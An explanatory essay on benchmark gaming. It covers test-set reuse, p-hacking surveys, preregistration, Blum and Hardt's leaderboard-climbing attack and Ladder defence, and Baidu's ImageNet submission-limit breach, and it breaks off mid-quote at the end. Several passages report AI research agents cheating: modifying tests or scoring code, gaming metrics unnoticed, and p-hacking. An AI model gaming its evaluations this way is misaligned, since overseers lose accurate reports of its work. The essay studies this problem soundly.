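# How strongly human researchers' norms prevent benchmark gaming

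## Benchmarks, the ways to game them and the norms meant to stop it

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn tasks from examples, compare methods mostly by benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed task with data and a scoring rule, and a method that beats the best earlier score counts as an advance. The score stands in for something harder to observe that the benchmark's makers want to measure, such as the ability to read handwriting. A researcher can sometimes raise the score without improving that ability, and doing so, knowingly or not, is called benchmark gaming.

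Researchers' norms are the field's shared expectations about fair testing and reporting. People who trust benchmark results often assume that these norms limit gaming. The assumption matters more now that research agents do part of the work. These are AI systems that propose, code, run and score experiments with little human direction. *CheatBench* (2026), which gives AI agents tasks that are meant to be done honestly but can be done dishonestly, found that cheating is common among current agents. Showing that agents differ from people in this respect would require knowing how people behave in the same position.

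### How a benchmark works

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, break a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, a dataset split in two, a metric and a leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998. The learning problem is to name the digit, from 0 to 9, in a small grey image. The training set holds 60,000 images from which the program learns, and its builder may use them in any way. The test set, or holdout, has 10,000 more, which the builder keeps out of training and uses only to score the finished program, or model. The metric is accuracy, the share of test images that the model gets right. The leaderboard is a public ranking of submissions by score. Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's creators, kept one on his website. *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, reproduces the February 1999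 version, with error rates from 12 percent for the simplest method down to 0.7 percent for the best neural network.

A researcher wants to know how well the model would do on digits that nobody has written yet. The test score estimates this in the way a poll estimates a vote. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the estimate is sound if the test examples are independent draws from one source, there are enough of them, and they are independent of the model. Gaming usually violates the last condition.

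Suppose a test set has 100 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and a program guesses by coin toss. It will score about 50. If its builder writes twenty such programs and keeps the best, that one will score about 59 by luck alone, and will fall back to about 50 on 100 new photographs. If the builder then changes one answer at a time and keeps each change that raises the score, a hundred or so further attempts will bring it to 100, even though the program never looks at the photographs. The first score was a fair measure of the program, but once the builder used scores to decide what to try next, the program began to fit the accidents of those particular photographs.

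Researchers call this adaptive overfitting, which means fitting the chance features of a test set by using past scores on it to choose the next model. Real model builders do not toss coins, and the harm from reuse depends on the size of the test set and how people use it. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, quote an early warning from a 1973 textbook by Richard Duda and Peter Hart, who called the practice "training on the testing data" and remarked that it often goes unnoticed until new test samples arrive. A later standard textbook advises keeping the test set in a vault until the analysis is over. Hardt and Recht observe that actual practice is very far from this, since researchers often run tens of thousands of evaluations on popular test sets.

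But a lower score on new data may come from distribution shift rather than overfitting. Distribution shift is a difference between two datasets in the kind of examples they hold. In the handwriting collection that MNIST was drawn from, the training digits came from employees of the US Census Bureau and the test digits from high-school students, so a model could score lower on the test digits without having overfitted. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups to remove the difference.

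### The speech tests of the late 1980s

Shared test sets became standard practice after trust in speech-recognition research collapsed, according to *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* (Liberman, 2015). In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, published a letter comparing speech-recognition researchers to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers" and accusing the field of living on glamour and deceit. From 1975 to 1986 the United States funded no research on speech recognition. Charles Wayne, an official on loan to DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, then found a way to restart it. The organisers would first publish the task, the training data and a set of practice data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a neutral party, would write the scoring software and apply it to data withheld for periodic public tests. Participants had to reveal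 their methods to the sponsor and to one another when the results came out.

The programme's first round of tests already had a written rule against reusing a test set, but the rule had exceptions. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) describes the protocol. Carnegie Mellon University and the company BBN received the test recordings in the last week of February, ran the tests themselves and could score them with their own software. The protocol forbade them to tune their systems by repeatedly analysing the test material, but it made exceptions for demonstrating different grammars, algorithms and system designs. Pallett conceded that use on this scale "constitutes training on test material".

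By June 1990 NIST was doing the scoring. Some laboratories also sent in results on test sets from earlier rounds. In *DARPA Resource Management Benchmark Test Results June 1990*, Pallett, Fiscus and Garofolo (1990) warned that these results might reflect the benefit of repeated use. The numbers are too mixed to show whether they did. AT&T's system got fewer words wrong on two older sets (5.2 and 4.7 percent) than on the new one (5.7 percent), but Carnegie Mellon's did slightly worse on the same older sets (4.6 and 4.8 percent) than on the new one (4.3 percent).

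Researchers complained at first that being tested was like being back in first grade. But the scoring was automatic and the code public, and by Liberman's account the people who had objected to being tested twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour. They presumably used the practice data and old test sets, since NIST held the new ones. Someone who checks a score every hour can still do so about four thousand times between official tests, and can use each result to guide the next attempt.

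The method spread widely. Liberman found that none of the 34 presentations at a 1983 conference on applied language processing used a published dataset or a formal metric. All 274 at the field's main conference in 2010 used published data and published evaluation methods. The practice of withholding test sets spread less widely. Moritz Hardt writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that statisticians wanted test sets locked in a vault, but machine-learning practitioners put them on the internet.

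### Four kinds of gaming

The ways of raising a score without improving anything fall into four kinds, which differ in how aware a person must be of what they are doing. Unwitting over-selection on the test set requires no awareness. A researcher tries ten settings, checks the test score each time, keeps the best and sincerely believes that score. This is already a form of leakage, which means that information about the test answers reaches the model during training or model choice. Other leakage belongs to the same kind as long as nobody intends it. In 1987 both contractors had the full list of sentences from which the test was drawn, and Pallett noted that some of their grammars had been fitted to it. Language models, which learn from vast amounts of web text, are subject to a form of leakage called contamination, in which benchmark questions or answers turn up in the training data. According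 to the essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, evaluators of such models neither know nor control what the training data contains.

Selective reporting means running several versions or analyses and publishing only the favourable ones. Researchers who do this know about the runs they left out, though they may think of them as failed trials rather than evidence. P-hacking, a closely related practice in the sciences, means trying analyses of the same data until one gives a statistically significant result. By contrast, the 1990 speech report includes AT&T's first run, with 6.0 percent of words wrong, alongside the debugged second run, with 5.7 percent. Shared benchmarks prevent one kind of selective reporting, which is searching for a dataset that flatters the method. As *Datasets* notes, researchers who use a prominent dataset are less open to suspicion of having done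 this.

Breaking submission rules is a more deliberate form of gaming, because the researcher must know a rule exists and act against it, for instance by submitting more often than a contest allows or training on forbidden data. According to *Datasets*, most contests restrict entrants in some way, both to prevent accidental overfitting to the leaderboard and to stop people from deliberately working out the hidden answers.

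In the most deliberate kind of gaming, the entrant rewrites the code that computes the score, or finds the answer file and copies it. Human researchers have often had the opportunity. The laboratories of 1987 could score their results with their own software, and practitioners later put test sets on the internet for everyone to use. An AI agent may have the opportunity too. It works inside a harness, the software that gives a model tools, runs the task and collects its answer, and those tools may be able to reach the scoring code. NIST, which also scored the speech systems, reports that the evaluation group METR saw models try, often successfully, to raise their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code. When an AI system earns a high score in a way its task-setters did not intend, it is usually called reward hacking, whether or not the system intended anything.

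This ordering is by intent, and an ordering by damage may be quite different. A forged score misleads people about one entry until somebody catches it, but over-selection by thousands of honest researchers could mislead a whole field about its rate of progress.

### What may hold a researcher back

A researcher may decline to raise a score by one of these routes out of a conviction that a number obtained that way is not a result. Such a conviction works even when nobody is checking. Pierce showed a similar conviction when he complained that work on speech recognition "has been an experience, not an experiment". Liberman credits the DARPA tests with creating a culture around shared data and a common metric, which many groups joined without funding.

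Fear of exposure and sanction works only when somebody might be caught. Wayne's demand that participants explain their methods in front of their rivals relied on this fear. So does *1GC-7RC* (2026), a set of research tasks for AI agents. The agents receive written rules in their instructions, and the organisers afterwards audit logs, files and tool-use records. They disqualify any run that touched the locked scorer, went online or got around the time limit. But the chance of detection can be low. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an account of AI agents doing safety research at Arcadia Impact, describes a run in which a researcher who knew the task well failed to notice that one agent had spent part of its time gaming the metric. The team discovered this when it analysed the logs.

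Limits of time, access and ideas also restrict gaming, and in 1987 they were severe. The organisers of that year's speech recognition tests had planned to use 1,200 recorded sentences but cut the number to 100, partly because of processing times. When speakers visited the laboratories to try the systems live, the machines recognised three to five sentences in half an hour. Nobody could have run thousands of variants against the test set on that equipment, even if they had been willing to. Contest organisers can also impose limits deliberately. The Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings that ran from 2006 to 2009, kept about three million ratings secret. It used half of them for the running leaderboard and the other half to decide the winner, so fitting quirks found only in the leaderboard half would not have helped a team win.

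Only conviction and the fear of sanction are norms. Limits on what researchers can do may produce an equally clean record and be mistaken for virtue, since a locked test set stops scrupulous and unscrupulous researchers alike. Changes in circumstances affect these restraints differently. Cheaper computing loosens the limits without changing conviction, while anonymous or unlogged submission weakens the fear of sanction. An agent that can run a hundred experiments overnight is free of a limit that still applies to a doctoral student. If that limit was what kept the student's scores honest, the student's norms contributed little.

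### The assumption and what would test it

The strongest version of the assumption that norms prevent benchmark gaming consists of three claims. First, human researchers often could raise a benchmark score without improving anything, but mostly refrain. Second, they refrain because of norms, and would continue to do so even if gaming became easy and safe. Third, AI research agents in the same position do not refrain. If all three claims hold, a score from human researchers deserves more trust than the same score from agents, and a laboratory that replaces people with agents loses a safeguard that it may never have written down.

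Fresh test data can be used to check the claim that researchers refrain from gaming benchmarks. If they have been gaming a benchmark for years, its leading models should do markedly worse on new examples collected in the same way, and the models that benefited most from reuse of the test set should drop the most. A small drop, or one that distribution shift explains, is only weak evidence for the claim, because scores may also hold up if reusing a test set does less harm than textbooks suggest, whether or not anyone held back.

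The effect of norms is harder to isolate. The best evidence comes from cases where gaming was easy and unlikely to be detected. If researchers over-select and report selectively wherever submissions are easy and private, their own conviction is weak. If gaming falls after a community starts to require disclosure, while the opportunities for it stay the same, then at least enforced norms work.

Comparing people with agents requires evidence from both on the same tasks, under the same rules, with the same access to the scorer and the same scrutiny. A high rate of tampering among agents is not enough by itself, and neither is the scarcity of known human cases, because those leave out everyone who was never caught. The answer may also differ by the kind of gaming. People might almost never tamper with the scoring code but still pick their best run as freely as agents do.

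## P-hacking in the sciences and what reduced it

Researchers in psychology and medicine have had the motive and opportunity to game their results for decades, usually with little risk of detection. Their fields have anonymous surveys of what researchers do in private, and a comparison of medical trials from before and after investigators had to publicly name their measure of success. Both kinds of evidence are scarce in machine learning.

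The score that matters in these fields is the p-value. When an experiment compares two groups, the p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment does nothing. By convention, a result with a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. A single planned test of a useless treatment therefore has a 5 percent chance of producing a false positive, which is a significant result when there is no real effect. Journals strongly prefer significant results. Replication Index's *The Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices in Social Psychology* (2021) reports that significant results make up over 90 percent of the results in psychology journals, a rate too high to accurately reflect how experiments turn out.

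### How flexible analysis produces false findings

If a treatment has no effect, the probability that at least one of two independent tests at the 5 percent level comes out significant is 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8 percent. Real analyses of one dataset overlap, so the risk grows more slowly than this formula implies and is easiest to find by simulation. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated 15,000 experiments with 20 participants in each group, drawing everyone's results from the same distribution so that any difference was due to chance. They then counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses reached significance.

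| Liberty the researcher takes | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| None: one planned test | 5% |
| A. Record two related outcomes, then report either one or their average | 9.5% |
| B. Test after 20 people per group and, if nothing shows, add 10 more per group and test again | 7.7% |
| C. Analyse with or without an adjustment for gender, or look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% |
| D. Run three conditions, then report any two of them or the trend across all three | 12.6% |
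| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

None of the four liberties looks like cheating. Together they make a false finding more likely than not, because the choices multiply. Three ways to treat the outcome, two sample sizes, three ways to treat gender and four ways to treat the conditions allow up to 72 analyses of one experiment. A stricter threshold only partly helps. With all four liberties, 21.5 percent of the simulated experiments still passed at 0.01, when only 1 percent should have.

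Checking results as they come in raises the risk of a false positive. When no effect exists, a researcher who starts with 10 people per group, tests again each time one person is added to each group, and stops at significance or at 50 per group will still find a significant effect 22 percent of the time. Simmons and colleagues found that many of their peers thought the practice had only a trivial effect on this risk.

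"False-Positive Psychology" also demonstrated p-hacking with real participants. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, and the Beatles group was almost a year and a half younger by date of birth (p = 0.040). Every number in the paper's first description of the experiment was true, but that description left out a third song, about ten other questions, and the experimenters' practice of checking the results after about every ten participants. The result also depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father, without which the p-value was 0.33.

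Most researchers who p-hack probably don't intend to deceive. Simmons and two fellow psychologists looked through about 30 articles and found that researchers had discarded reaction times as "too fast" at cut-offs ranging from 100 to 300 milliseconds, all of them defensible. A researcher who tries several cut-offs and finds that one gives a significant result can easily believe that it was the right one all along. The three psychologists said that they too had often yielded to the pressure to find such results.

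### How many researchers do it

The simulation shows what the liberties would do if researchers took them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012) investigated how many do. It sent an anonymous survey to 5,964 psychologists at major American universities, asking whether they had ever engaged in each of ten practices, and 2,155 responded. To encourage honesty, the researchers promised some respondents that they would donate to a charity of the respondent's choice, and donate more if the answers were more truthful. They judged truthfulness with a published algorithm that compared people's answers about themselves with their guesses about everyone else's.

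| Practice | Admitted, no incentive | Admitted, with incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Left out some of a study's outcome measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Decided whether to collect more data after checking for significance | 55.9% | 58.0% |
| Reported only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Decided whether to exclude data after seeing the effect of doing so | 38.2% | 43.4% |
| Presented an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
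| Stopped early because the desired result had appeared | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsified data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Among those who finished the survey with the incentive, 94 percent admitted at least one of the ten practices. The incentive nearly tripled admissions of falsifying data but hardly changed the answers about practices that respondents considered acceptable. Respondents seem to be ashamed of some practices and to conceal them. For the most serious practice, this shame also matches behaviour fairly well, since falsification stayed rare even with the incentive.

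Psychologists held a norm against p-hacking, but many made an exception for themselves when it came to the milder practices. Respondents who had used a practice rated their own conduct an average of 1.70 on a scale from 0 (indefensible) to 2 (defensible). In a follow-up survey, John and colleagues asked 504 of the participants whether the same practices were defensible in general, and the average was below 0.75 in every subfield.

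Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, objected that some of the survey's questions would catch innocent people. Careful researchers run many side analyses that no journal would print, so they would have to admit to leaving out measures. The larger objection was that "prevalence" is the wrong word for the share of researchers who have ever used a practice, because that share doesn't show how often they use it. If 60 percent of researchers have ever left out a measure, and those who do so do it in a tenth of their studies, the practice affects 6 percent of studies. Fiedler and Schwarz reworded the questions, put them to 1,138 German psychologists and also asked in what share of their published findings they had done each thing. The share of psychologists who had ever used a practice was about five times the share of findings in which it was used.

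The American survey offers some support for this objection. In a smaller study of 133 people at a conference, John and colleagues let respondents choose a frequency instead of yes or no, and 64 percent of the admissions were "once or twice". But respondents also admitted to more practices on that scale, about six out of 25, compared with fewer than four on the yes-or-no version. Some occasional users had evidently been answering "no", so the main survey may have undercounted people who had ever used these practices.

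Later surveys separated the share of researchers who use a questionable practice from how often they use it. In *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024) asked 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in four other countries about their recent publications only, which rules out a single lapse in graduate school. Nine in ten admitted at least one of the nine practices they were shown, and the typical respondent admitted three. Among those asked about p-hacking, 38 percent in Denmark and 43 percent in the other countries admitted it. Averaged over all the practices, the share of researchers who admitted a practice was about three times its estimated frequency in publications. Selective reporting also occurs outside psychology. In *Questionable research practices in ecology and evolution*, Fraser, Parker and colleagues (2018) surveyed 807 ecologists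 and evolutionary biologists, and 64 percent reported having left out results at least once because they were not significant.

Fiedler and Schwarz are right about what a reader should infer about a randomly chosen paper. Their correction is weaker evidence of restraint, because a researcher whose first analysis comes out significant has no reason to try a second. Someone who p-hacks in one study out of five may be resisting temptation in the other four, or may have found significant results there on the first try.

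### Conviction, detection and the published record

*Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in the Netherlands and received complete answers from 6,813. Of these, 51.3 percent said they had frequently engaged in at least one of 11 questionable practices in the previous three years. The list includes poor note-taking and neglect of junior colleagues, so this figure is not a rate of p-hacking. The most common practice was more closely related to p-hacking: 17.5 percent frequently failed to submit valid negative studies for publication. To ask about fabrication and falsification, the survey used a technique that mixes chance into the replies so that no single answer incriminates anyone. An estimated 8.3 percent had fabricated or falsified something at least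 once.

Gopalakrishna and colleagues also compared respondents' attitudes with their behaviour. Respondents endorsed scientific norms strongly, at 6.1 out of 7, but rated their peers' adherence at only 4.2. Researchers one standard deviation higher in endorsement had 12 percent lower odds of frequent questionable practice, while those one standard deviation higher in publication pressure had 22 percent higher odds. A stronger belief that reviewers would detect wrongdoing was associated with nearly 40 percent lower odds of fabrication or falsification, but was not associated with questionable practices. This would make sense if fear of exposure deters only acts that a reviewer could recognise as offences. Reviewers cannot see an unreported analysis, and many people would excuse it anyway. However, these are correlations among volunteers, and the response rate was 21 percent at the institutions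 where it could be calculated.

P-hacking should also be detectable in published results, even if no researcher admits to it. All p-values are equally likely if a treatment has no effect, and smaller ones are more common if it has a real effect. Neither case produces a rise just below 0.05, but researchers who keep adjusting an analysis until it barely passes would produce one. Head, Holman and colleagues (2015), in *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, used a computer to collect p-values from open-access papers. In medicine and health, they counted 1,785 values between 0.045 and 0.05 and 1,477 between 0.04 and 0.045. In psychology, the counts were 50 and 29. Earlier studies of smaller sets of journals, including one by Brodeur and colleagues, had found similar signs.

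The bump in p-values just below 0.05 is real but small. About three quarters of all the significant p-values were below 0.025, compared with the half expected if none of the effects existed. Head and colleagues concluded that most researchers were studying effects that exist, and that p-hacking probably does not change the consensus drawn from meta-analyses, which pool many studies of one question. The studies most open to p-hacking are small, and meta-analyses give small studies little weight. Head and colleagues also examined 12 meta-analysis datasets from evolutionary biology, where the bump disappeared once they removed 16 results that the original papers had wrongly labelled as below 0.05.

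But the size of the bump is a poor measure of how much p-hacking occurs. In *Problems in using p-curve analysis and text-mining to detect rate of p-hacking*, Bishop and Thompson (2016) simulated an experimenter who records several unrelated outcomes and reports only the significant ones. This produced no bump, because a p-value that is significant by chance is no more likely to fall near 0.05 than anywhere else below it. Psychologists also admitted to leaving out outcomes more often than to any other practice. The published record is therefore consistent with p-hacking that is common and mostly mild, but it cannot rule out a good deal more.

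### What happened when researchers had to commit in advance

Simmons and colleagues proposed letting researchers choose how to collect and analyze their data but requiring them to disclose those choices. Authors would have to state their rule for stopping data collection, list every variable and condition, and report results with and without any exclusions or adjustments. Authors can ordinarily omit an awkward fact without consequences, but under these rules they would have to write a false statement to hide it, which could end a career. However, full disclosure makes papers look worse, and Simmons and colleagues judged that the complete version of the Beatles study would be nearly impossible to publish.

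To preregister a study, a researcher files a dated plan, with the hypothesis and the analysis, before collecting the data. In a registered report, a journal reviews that plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results, so the researcher gains nothing by turning a null result into a positive one.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart-medicine trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on their primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8 percent) did. None of the earlier trials had registered before publication. All of the later ones had registered in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database that required investigators to declare their primary outcome.

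Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the investigators had been free to make that measure the main result afterward, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48 to 56 percent), which is close to the old rate. This suggests that researchers could still have picked a favorable result, but stopped doing so once a public record would have exposed them.

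Kaplan and Irvin did not claim that registration caused the fall, and they weighed several rivals:

- **Tougher comparisons.** Later trials might have tested drugs against effective treatments, not placebos. In fact the share using a placebo barely changed, from 60 to 64 percent.
- **Better ordinary care.** As routine treatment improves, a new drug has less to add. They accepted this as a possible alternative.
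- **More involvement by the institute.** It took a direct part in nearly 80 percent of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.
- **Stricter reporting rules.** New standards for describing trials came in at about the same time.

In the paper's trial lists, about half of the earlier trials used an indirect measure of success, such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, while only four of the later ones did. Indirect measures are often easier to shift, but the success rate also fell among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, from about 7 in 14 to 1 in 21. The funding dates are less favourable to registration. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the 1997 law that created the registry, so they must have registered after they began. A mid-trial declaration still binds investigators who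 have not seen the results, but it cannot have shaped the original design.

Other registered trials succeeded more often. *How Can the Evidence from Global Large-scale Clinical Trials for Cardiovascular Diseases be Improved?*, a 2011 analysis of registered cardiovascular trials, found that among trials with published results, 55 percent of those funded by industry met their main goal, compared with 25 percent of those with other funding. Success included showing that a treatment was no worse than the alternative, which is easier than showing that it was better. Even so, registration alone does not push the success rate down to 8 percent, and some of the fall probably reflects which questions the institute chose to fund.

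If registration accounts for only half of the fall, about a quarter of the earlier trials still owed their success to a choice made after the fact. These were expensive, publicly funded trials on matters of life and death, and the people running them would have said they believed in honest testing. Their norms did not prevent this when nobody could see the choice. This is strong evidence against relying on conviction alone, though 55 trials are too few, and too much else changed around 2000, to give a firm estimate of how many trials were affected.

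Enforced rules also have gaps. *Update on the clinical trial landscape*, a 2022 analysis of the same registry, found that 36 percent of trials completed in 2007, the year its results database opened, had posted results there. For trials completed in earlier years, the figure was between 8.7 and 24.5 percent. P-hacking can also take years to expose. Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell University produced influential findings for more than a decade before investigators showed that its members had repeatedly re-sliced their data, and journals retracted 18 papers.

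### What carries over to benchmarks

Machine-learning researchers can make almost the same undisclosed choices that allow p-hacking. Their papers usually report a score instead of a p-value, but they also decide how many versions to train, when to stop and which datasets to show. A reader who sees only the reported score cannot tell whether it came from one attempt or 200. Publishing the code does not solve this. Simmons and colleagues rejected open data as a cure for p-hacking because authors who are allowed to leave a condition out of the paper can also leave it out of the posted files, and the same is true of code.

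Preregistration transfers less easily to benchmarks. It works because researchers commit to a plan before the data exist, whereas anyone can try a public test set before filing a plan. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, addressed the same problem in studies that use a language model to label data. A researcher can reword the instructions until the model gives the desired answer (and AI research systems, they note, p-hack without human direction). They propose registering the whole procedure and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tried this on two tasks where the true answer was known, including estimating how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. Settings that had produced a false finding on one model failed to do so on the next in 73.9 and 72.7 percent of cases. In their own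 preregistered test, six out of seven failed. The equivalent for a benchmark is to collect the test set only after the models are final.

Benchmarks have a large advantage over experiments on people because a finished model can be copied exactly. Anyone with a copy can check for damage from a reused test set by scoring the same model on fresh data, without relying on researchers' confessions or bumps in the distribution of p-values. A psychologist who doubts a finding must recruit new participants, and if the effect does not appear, its defenders can blame the new sample or laboratory. Fresh data will not expose every hidden choice, however. If researchers spent weeks adjusting their own method and an afternoon on a rival's, the comparison will be just as unfair on the new data.

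## The 2015 warnings: reused test sets and the Baidu case

Scoring many models on one test set carries the same statistical risk as trying several analyses of one psychology experiment. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) treated the two as one problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, and over the next year they and others worked out how inaccurate the scores from a reused test set could be in the worst case. Meanwhile, a team at Baidu, the Chinese search company, was submitting entries to the best-known benchmark in machine learning about four times as often as the organisers allowed. The theory can be used to estimate how much the extra submissions helped.

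### Why reuse weakens the guarantee

If a researcher fixes k models before seeing any scores on a test set of n examples, the probability that any score differs from its model's true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Blum and Hardt (2015) derive this formula in *The Ladder* by bounding the probability for one model and multiplying by k. Solving for ε gives a bound on the largest error that grows like √(log k / n), so it increases slowly as models are added. With 10,000 test examples and 95 percent confidence, a single model's score is within 1.4 percentage points of its true accuracy. The margin is 2.2 points for 400 models and 3.0 for a million.

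The formula fails once the researcher looks at each score before building the next model. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, recover a weaker guarantee by counting. Say the researcher learns one bit from each submission, such as whether it scored above 50 percent. After k submissions there are 2^k possible histories of answers, and each history could have led to a different next model. The guarantee has to cover every model the researcher might have built, so 2^k takes the place of k in the formula. The logarithm of 2^k is proportional to k, and the error therefore grows like √(k/n). With 400 submissions and 10,000 examples, the margin widens from 2.2 points to about 12. (A full score carries more than one bit, which makes the bound somewhat worse.)

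Adaptive questions also require more data. To keep every estimate within a fixed margin, a researcher whose questions are fixed in advance needs a test set that grows with the logarithm of the number of questions. Dwork and colleagues showed in 2014 that with adaptive questions and ordinary scoring, the test set has to grow in direct proportion to that number. The standard solution, a fresh test set for every decision, requires just as much data, which is why people reuse the old one. Dwork and colleagues instead added random noise to each answer, so that the required size grows only with the square root of the number of questions. The 2015 paper used this method in a "reusable holdout". If a model's score on the hidden data is close to its score on the training data, the researcher learns only that the two agree. Otherwise, the researcher receives the hidden-data score with noise added.

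All these bounds describe the worst case. Dwork and colleagues thought they saw overfitting from test-set reuse in real competitions on Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning contests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* later compared scores in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

### Climbing a leaderboard with coin flips

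Blum and Hardt showed that reaching the worst case takes very little skill. In a contest with 10,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, each set by a coin toss, no method can have a true accuracy above 50 percent. If a contestant submits 400 lists of random guesses, their scores will scatter around 50 percent with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of the 400 will, on average, score about three standard deviations above 50 percent, or about 51.5 percent.

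Combining the lists works much better:

1. The contestant notes which lists scored below 50 percent and flips every answer in them. A list that was right 49.6 percent of the time becomes right 50.4 percent of the time.
2. For each label, the contestant takes the majority vote of all 400 lists.

After the flipping, the average list is right on 50.4 percent of the labels. Each label therefore gets about 201.6 correct votes out of 400, where chance would give 200. This gain is small compared with the random scatter of 10 votes, but it applies to all 10,000 labels and raises the majority vote's accuracy to about 56 percent. On new labels, the majority vote is still right half the time.

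The flipping comes from the code in Hardt (2017), *Climbing a shaky ladder*. The original attack threw away the lists that scored below half, which would give about 54.5 percent here.

| Random submissions | Best single list | Majority vote after flipping | True accuracy of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 400 | 51.5% | 56.3% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 51.7% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

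The gain from picking the best list grows as √(log k / n) and soon levels off. The gain from the vote grows as √(k/n), so quadrupling the submissions roughly doubles it. The vote uses one bit of feedback per submission, and at 400 submissions its gain is about half of the 12 points that the counting argument allows.

Blum and Hardt ran their version of the attack on a simulated contest with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which were used to compute the public leaderboard score. That score kept improving while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance. Kaggle's rounding of scores to five decimal places did not prevent the attack, because with 4,000 labels it still works when scores are off by up to 1.6 points.

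Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, point out that the attack resembles common techniques for improving results, such as averaging the models that scored well. A researcher could run a weaker form of the attack in good faith, using real models instead of random guesses.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed giving contestants less feedback. Their algorithm, the Ladder, compares each new entry with the same team's best score so far. If the new score is better by a set margin, the team sees it, rounded to the nearest multiple of that margin. Otherwise, the team sees its previous best again and learns only that it has not clearly improved.

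This helps because, with a margin of one point, there can be at most about a hundred improvements between 0 and 100 percent, however many entries a team submits. The counting argument therefore has to cover far fewer than 2^k possible histories, and the worst-case error falls to roughly the cube root of log(kn)/n. The error again depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm, but because of the cube root, a larger test set reduces it less than it does with fixed models.

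A second version of the Ladder uses a statistical test to set the margin. In the coin-flip contest, that margin would be about 0.7 points. Since the best of 400 random lists is only 1.5 points above chance, the contestant would usually see two or three different scores, too few for the voting strategy to work.

Under the Ladder, a team with a small but real improvement gets no credit for it. When Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to re-score 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle contest on judging photo quality, the rankings hardly changed. They also compared the top entry on the public leaderboard with each of the nine below it, using data that had played no part in the ranking. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that only two of the nine differences were significant. Most of the differences in rank that the Ladder might have hidden could therefore have been due to chance.

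Hardt later found a way around it. A contestant who is sure of some easy answers can get them wrong on purpose at first and then correct a few at a time, so that each entry clears the margin and receives a new score. Hardt's "Shaky Ladder" adds random noise to the comparisons and the scores, and in simulation a modest amount of noise mostly neutralised the trick.

The simplest form of the Ladder also depends on participants' conduct, because it keeps one record per team and fails if a team competes under several names. In their paper, dated February 17, 2015, Blum and Hardt noted that contest terms usually forbid this, and they offered a more conservative version that doesn't assume each team uses one name.

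### Baidu's 200 submissions

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs whose organisers ran a yearly contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The main measure was the error rate, the share of images for which none of a program's five best guesses was correct. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto achieved 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up, and the result set off the boom in neural networks. By early 2015 the margins had become tiny. Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94 percent in February, and Google reported 4.82 percent soon afterwards. On May 11 Baidu reported 4.58 percent, down from its earlier 5.98 percent.

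The organisers kept the labels of the 100,000 test images on their own server. A researcher could upload a model's answers and receive a score, and the upload page carried the warning "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week." Matthew Zeiler, head of the image-recognition company Clarifai, explained that the limit was needed because anyone who knows the test set can adjust a model's settings to suit it (quoted in Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test*, 2015).

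On May 19 ImageNet (2015) announced that one group had used multiple accounts to get around the submission limit. A fuller notice from ImageNet (2015), dated June 2, named Baidu. Between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015, the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions, including more than 40 from March 15 to 19. The organisers noticed on May 14, three days after Baidu announced its record. They told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's and asked it to stay out of the contest and off the server for 12 months. The press reported this request as a ban.

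Baidu's team apologised for what it called a mistake and added a note to its paper. The company then investigated and in June dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu. VentureBeat quoted the company's statement that a team leader had "directed junior engineers to submit more than two submissions per ...".

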